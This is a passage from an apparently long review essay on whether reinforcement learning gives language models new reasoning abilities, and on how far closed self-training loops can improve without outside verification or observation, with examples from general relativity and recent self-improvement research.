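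*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found gains at large k on logic puzzles, which are probably less common than mathematics in pretraining data. On AIME, its 7B model followed the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, but its trained 32B model stayed ahead of the original at every k tested, so unfamiliar tasks don't fully explain the gains.

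Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute lower pass@32 after reinforcement learning to the usual practice of fine-tuning on worked solutions first. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining. On school mathematics, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the worked solutions had already shown the model most of what it could otherwise have discovered.

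This can't fully account for the earlier results, because the mathematics models in the study by Yue and colleagues also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the original models in the study by Yue and colleagues caught up only after more attempts than that.

### What "could not" means

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of writing any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Saying the original model "could not" produce an answer therefore has to mean that it succeeds less often than some stated rate, which should depend on how many attempts someone could realistically make.

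Experiments can measure only fairly high success rates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. That many failures show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 2.3%, but they can't distinguish a rate of one in 200 from one in a billion.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gives an example of a model that had some of the ability being tested even though it scored zero. Qu taught small models two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 41385 into 13854 and then 43854. The test problems required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, it was right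 in 48% of attempts, averaged over three runs. However, the original model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of them only once, its success rate on the training problems was about one in 21,000, which was enough for training to build on.

Guessing causes the opposite error, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On school mathematics, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23. On AIME, the figures were 5 and 4 of 6. The original model also overtook the trained one in programming, where passing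 every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

### Reliable parts and long chains

A model can also learn to solve a whole problem by getting better at each step. If a solution takes ten steps, errors are independent, and the model gets each step right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). If training raises each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 60% of the time. With fifty steps, improving each step from 50% to 99% raises the success rate from about one in 10¹⁵ to 61%. No realistic amount of sampling from the original model could match that, even though it could already do every step.

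Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of algebra, one of which described moves on a Rubik's cube. They trained models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the original models had never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well before training.

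The original model might have solved some of those problems with more attempts. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time gets all five right 0.24% of the time. It would usually fail in all 128 attempts, but it would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The argument that training reached new answers is much stronger for longer chains of steps, which the original model would need far more attempts to complete.

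Training a model on separate skills doesn't always teach it to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single insertions and deletions in lists and other data structures, and others on sequences of these operations (*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Training on sequences also helped with single operations, but training on single operations helped little with sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both.

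Getting better at individual steps doesn't help if the model struggles to choose the next step and carry the result forward. Reinforcement learning on whole problems can teach a model to do both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using models that knew two functions but had not learned to apply one to the other's result. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that such training works only if the model has first mastered the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that the models in its experiments also needed some worked examples of combined problems.

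Qu's results may explain why these studies disagree. All three of Qu's models could do each operation almost perfectly before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of attempts in which they solved the combined problems.

| Model | Taught single operations only, before → after reinforcement learning | Also given 100 combined examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
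| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Training worked when the model occasionally solved a combined problem by itself, whether through luck or because of the examples. Coverage therefore determines whether this kind of learning can start, as well as how much computation sharpening takes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, fewer than 1% of these groups of eight contain a success. Training on those few successes can raise the success rate, and the improved model may then begin to solve problems that were previously too hard to provide any training signal. A verifier can thus extend a model's abilities over many rounds, although each round starts from something the current model can already do.

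### Loops without a verifier

A majority vote will almost never select an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, so training on votes usually makes such an answer even rarer. This fits the knights-and-knaves experiments, in which training on a model's own verdicts hardly changed how often it solved a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts. Simple self-distillation raised the share of hard programming problems solved at least once in five attempts, but five attempts are far too few to show that the original model couldn't have solved them.

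The argument from combining skills is more promising for closed loops, because a vote among the model's own answers can work on each step of a problem even when it would fail on the whole problem. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time and its wrong answers vary. If it treats each step as a separate question, the right answer wins nearly every vote. Training on the winning answers could teach the model to get each step right almost every time, raising its success rate on the whole problem from about 0.1% to nearly 100% without any outside verdict.

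The same procedure can also make a problem impossible for the model to solve. Before training, a model might give the right answer to one step with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and solve the whole problem about 0.08% of the time. Voting selects the wrong answer, and training on it reduces the success rate to zero, however reliable the other nine steps become. The model also has to divide the problem into steps and connect the results, which practice on single steps often fails to teach.

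### An experiment that would decide it

Sampling alone can't settle whether the original model would ever have found a solution, but it can help to calculate how likely the original was to write a correct solution that the trained model produced. Yue and colleagues did something close to this for two AIME problems and found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the original, meaning that the original predicted them well on average.

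A few unlikely tokens can make a solution very hard to find while barely changing that average. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the original model gives ten of them a probability of 1% each, when each would need 50% for the solution to be easy to find. Those ten tokens raise the perplexity by only about 4%, but they make the solution about 10¹⁷ times less likely. The original might still reach the answer through another solution, so the calculation has to cover many solutions. One way to do this is to sample solutions from the trained model and average the ratio of the original's probability to the trained model's, counting wrong solutions as zero. This estimates how often the original would succeed through solutions the trained model produces, although the estimate becomes very noisy for long solutions.

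A decisive experiment would combine this calculation with a model pretrained on fully known data, so that nobody could attribute its successes to forgotten examples. Copies of the model would train on the same problems, one using a verifier, one using majority votes on whole answers, and one using majority votes on single steps. Another copy would remain untrained and use the same total amount of computation for extra attempts at the test problems. If a trained copy solved problems that the untrained copy missed, and the original's calculated success rate on them was far too low for sampling to find the answers, training would have added an ability in every practical sense.

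*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closest to this design. It uses a small model with known pretraining data, and problems that require rewriting strings of symbols by fixed rules, so every step can be checked. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct solutions improved results early, but the gains then levelled off. Both methods used an outside check on the final answers. A closed-loop version of this test would replace that check with the model's own votes on each step.

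## What computation cannot supply and how far a loop can run without it

A closed loop can never determine how the sealed coin landed, however much mathematics it works through. For most scientific questions, part of the answer follows from existing observations and part depends on observations that nobody has made yet.

### Questions that need an observation

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
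| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | Computation, if a proof or disproof exists |
| Who wins from this chess position with perfect play? | Computation |
| Does this program meet an exact specification? | Computation, though no method works for every program |
| What do these old measurements imply about a planet's orbit? | Computation |
| How did the coin land? | Observation |
| How strong is gravity? | Measurement |
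| Which of two theories is right, if both fit all the data? | A new observation on which their predictions differ |

A single equation can combine derivable and contingent parts. General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, says that

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and T_ik describes the matter and energy that cause it. Einstein required the equation to reproduce Newton's law of gravity where gravity is weak and objects move slowly. This requirement determines the value of κ, but only because people had already measured how strongly objects attract each other. In a universe where gravity was twice as strong, the same reasoning would lead to the same equation with κ twice as large. A reasoner without measurements of gravity couldn't tell which of these universes it was in.

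Measurements can also leave the choice of theory open. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel time of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected a difference, because physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether and that the Earth was moving through it, but they found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes two responses. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected difference. Einstein's special relativity instead made the speed of light the same for all observers moving at constant velocity.

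If two theories give a result the same probability, observing that result doesn't change how likely one is compared with the other. Further computation can still help by exposing a contradiction in one theory, showing that one is simpler, or finding a case where their predictions differ. If it finds such a case, someone still has to observe the result to learn which prediction is right.

### Mercury and the bending of starlight

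Two tests of general relativity show what computation and observation each contributed. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly in a way that Newton's laws didn't explain, and they suspected an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. On 18 November 1915, Einstein announced that his new equations gave the observed shift. The observations were decades old, so he had gained strong support for his theory by calculation alone. A closed loop that started with those records could in principle have done the same.

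The theory also predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight. Arthur Eddington's measurement of this came only years later. Suppose that, before it, a reasoner gave general relativity a probability of 30%. Suppose also that general relativity gave the observed result a probability of 90%, while the alternatives gave it 10%. The observation then raises the theory's probability to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

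The figures are invented. No amount of thought could have justified that increase before the result was in, because the reasoner had to allow for the chance that the result would count against the theory.

### What the evidence implied in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test would partly measure how much of the theory was already implicit in the evidence.

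*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) answers that there was very little data to learn from. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Adding Vulcan would also have been a much smaller change than replacing the geometry of space and time.

Zahavy thinks a language model could have done other parts of the work, such as identifying the conflict between Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which light has a constant speed, and Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could also plausibly have derived the equations. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913 but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that they didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting this mistake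 took two years, and an automated search might have found it sooner.

Zahavy thinks the model would have had no way to arrive at the assumptions themselves. The central one was the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy argues that a model trained only on text has no comparable physical experience.

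This argument is about how a model would search, and it leaves open what the evidence contained. Einstein didn't need a new experiment to reach the equivalence principle. Experiments had already shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that determines an object's weight equals the mass that resists its acceleration. The equivalence principle explains this equality, which Newton's theory leaves unexplained. Smolin (2015) argues in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* that Einstein's insights came from seeking a coherent account of how nature works. If so, the discovery resembles the search for consistent beliefs that Qiu and colleagues hope for. The records of 1911 may well have been enough to make general relativity a serious candidate, though not to confirm it.

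### Models trained on old text

Several groups have begun to build models for tests of this kind. One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that the training text contains 260 billion tokens from sources such as books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

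*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that an independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He described to it observations that had led to quantum theory, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, and mainly imitated the language of old physics texts.

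Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult because digitized collections contain wrong dates and modern additions. 张 reports that the model with the 1930 cut-off could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cut-off date, its training data probably contains later text. Asking a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is no substitute for training only on earlier text, because what it learned from later text can still influence its answers.

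*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can help. A model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, two explanations for why distant exploding stars look fainter than expected. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced the names, it was right in 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It still recognized relativity every time because the formula revealed which theory it was. The experiment was small, and stronger models may do better, but a model's success at explaining a famous discovery is weak evidence that it could have made the discovery.

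The failures of the historical models are also weak evidence about what a stronger system could derive from the same records, because these models are small by current standards and have little text to learn from.

### Why imitation has no direction

The 1911 test requires one discovery. A more ambitious hope is recursive self-improvement, in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965 and expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion". Zenil and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that training on generated text isn't recursive self-improvement, however much text a model can produce.

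Suppose a model produces text with distribution Q, and a successor with distribution R trains on it. The successor's average loss is

E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

The entropy H(Q) doesn't depend on the successor. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q.

A model trained on a limited number of samples from the previous model copies it imperfectly. These chance errors don't favour better answers, but they do reduce variety. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the probability that two randomly drawn outputs differ. If each model reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the one before, this probability is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. With 1,000 samples per round, about half the variety is left after 700 rounds.

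To improve, a loop therefore needs a standard that distinguishes better outputs from merely different ones. Generating proposals has become very easy, so checking them increasingly limits progress. Zenil and colleagues compare this with science, which can be reliable even though many ideas are wrong, because failed experiments and contradictions lead scientists to discard them.

### Independence from people and isolation from the world

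A system can be corrected without people. An automated laboratory could run experiments, read its instruments and revise its theories when the measurements contradicted them, all with nobody present. Conversely, people could supervise a loop closely without giving it any useful correction, for example by approving whatever answers the model already gives.

For this reason, Zenil and colleagues don't regard self-play in chess or the search for computer-checked proofs as exceptions to their argument. In both cases, the system produces nearly all the data, but its confidence doesn't affect who wins or whether a proof is valid. Their objection applies to loops in which the same family of models supplies the proposals, the training targets and the judgements. A rising score may then show only that the models agree with each other more.

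### When the judge has to improve too

The rules of chess can stay the same however strong the players become, but a system meant to improve at everything can't rely on one fixed score. When it studies an unfamiliar process, it has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which results are measurement errors. It therefore needs to get better at judging, and something has to determine whether its new judgements are better than its old ones.

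Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Practical systems rely on measured performance instead. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, develops its judges and agents together in limited stages to keep the judging standard from shifting too quickly.

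Schaul suggests a more lenient approach for his closed system, in which a model trains by playing many small language games. A higher-level judge would keep the games that turned out to help. It is easier to see afterwards that a game did harm than to design a perfect one. But if the higher-level judge learns only from the system's own opinions, it can drift as any other judge can. Schaul also says anyone who built a superintelligent system should keep checking it from outside.

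The problem is easier to manage in formal subjects. If someone writes a faster proof checker, the old checker can verify a proof that the two follow the same rules. No comparable proof shows that a new way of judging essays or scientific theories is better than the old one.

### How much outside data is enough

Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how much correction a loop needs. Let P be the true distribution and Q_t the model's distribution at round t. Each round mixes in outside data with weight α_t:

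Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_t − P)

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. After n rounds, the initial error has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₙ)

Suppose the share of outside data is 1/(t+1), so that it falls from one half to a third, a quarter and so on. The product is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

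which approaches zero. If the share is 1/(t+1)² instead, each factor equals t(t+2)/(t+1)², and nearly everything cancels out to leave

(n+2) / (2(n+1))

This approaches one half, so half of the initial error remains for ever.

| Rounds completed | Error left with share 1/(t+1) | Error left with share 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Whether the error vanishes depends on S, the sum of the shares of outside data. Since 1 − α is never greater than e^(−α), the remaining error is at most e^(−S), which falls to zero if S grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64. A loop can therefore correct itself completely even if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast.

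With a finite number of samples, random errors also have to fade. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough to also require that the number of outside examples per round keeps growing, which it can do even as their share shrinks. For instance, if round t uses (t+1)² examples and the outside share is 1/(t+1), then round 9 has 10 outside examples among 100, and round 99 has 100 among 10,000.

This highly simplified model assumes that the outside data come from exactly the right distribution and that the successor fits the mixture perfectly. Even a large share of real text may teach a language model nothing if it repeats what the model already knows. A single failed experiment, however, can overturn a theory. Proof checkers and physical laws also correct a loop without supplying any of its training text.

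### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which looks like the process Good imagined, but they aren't closed loops because they run experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it still relies on outside benchmarks and criteria designed by people.

AI research is unusual among the sciences because many of its experiments are computations. The code, the data and the random numbers determine how a training run turns out, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict the result. A sealed data centre could therefore test many ideas for better training methods, if it started with enough text and test questions. It would have to measure its own hardware to find out how fast a new method ran. It couldn't detect that its test questions no longer reflected what people needed,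 or that the world had changed since its text was collected.

### Cost, search and the supply of tasks

Knowing a system's rules doesn't always let you predict its behaviour quickly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. For some systems, the only way to find out what happens after a million steps may be to run all million steps. A better model can't skip those steps by learning from earlier runs.

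Search often takes even more computation. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are 10 options at each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Trying a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. If training taught the system to narrow the options to two per step, the search would take about one second. But at two options per step, a 100-step proof again has about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Training can greatly extend the range of problems a system can solve, but longer problems remain out of reach unless it also learns larger steps, such as reusable lemmas.

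AlphaProof's results also suggest diminishing returns, since ten times as much computation in its most intensive mode solved only a few more of the past olympiad problems. A loop needs a continuing supply of tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, but the programs that models set themselves in Absolute Zero became repetitive.

### How far checkable subjects could carry a loop

Even with these limits, a loop could make a lot of progress in subjects with fixed rules, including mathematics, algorithms and much of programming. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that computation can settle a question people had failed to answer for over a century. In May 2026, an AI system also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 notes that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told reporters this was a real conceptual advance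 because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas from existing work.

Progress of this kind could speed up further progress, since faster algorithms reduce the compute needed for search and training. It could also help with physics. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that symmetry, simplicity and new mathematics have often guided physicists to a theory before any experiment tested it. A loop that was very good at mathematics might also find theories this way.

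The case against self-training is that a checker can confirm an answer without showing which questions are worth asking. Shalyt and colleagues regard choosing questions and principles as the main skill that AI systems for physics still lack. Many of the best-known systems predict weather or protein shapes very well but state no general law, so they offer no explicit theory for an experiment to refute. In an experiment Mullainathan worked on, a model learned from simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but its predictions implied a different, incorrect law for each planetary system.

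Gains in subjects with checkable answers also may not carry over to other subjects. In Absolute Zero, training on programming tasks raised mathematics scores, but mathematics also has definite answers, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of it. Such training is much less likely to improve a model's medical judgement when nobody has run the relevant trial.

Computation can still reduce the number of observations that science needs. Suppose 1,000 equally likely theories fit all the existing data. If each experiment rules out only one, finding the right theory could take up to 999 experiments. If a system can work out what every theory predicts and find experiments that each rule out half of the remaining theories, about ten are enough, though better reasoning can't reduce that number to zero.
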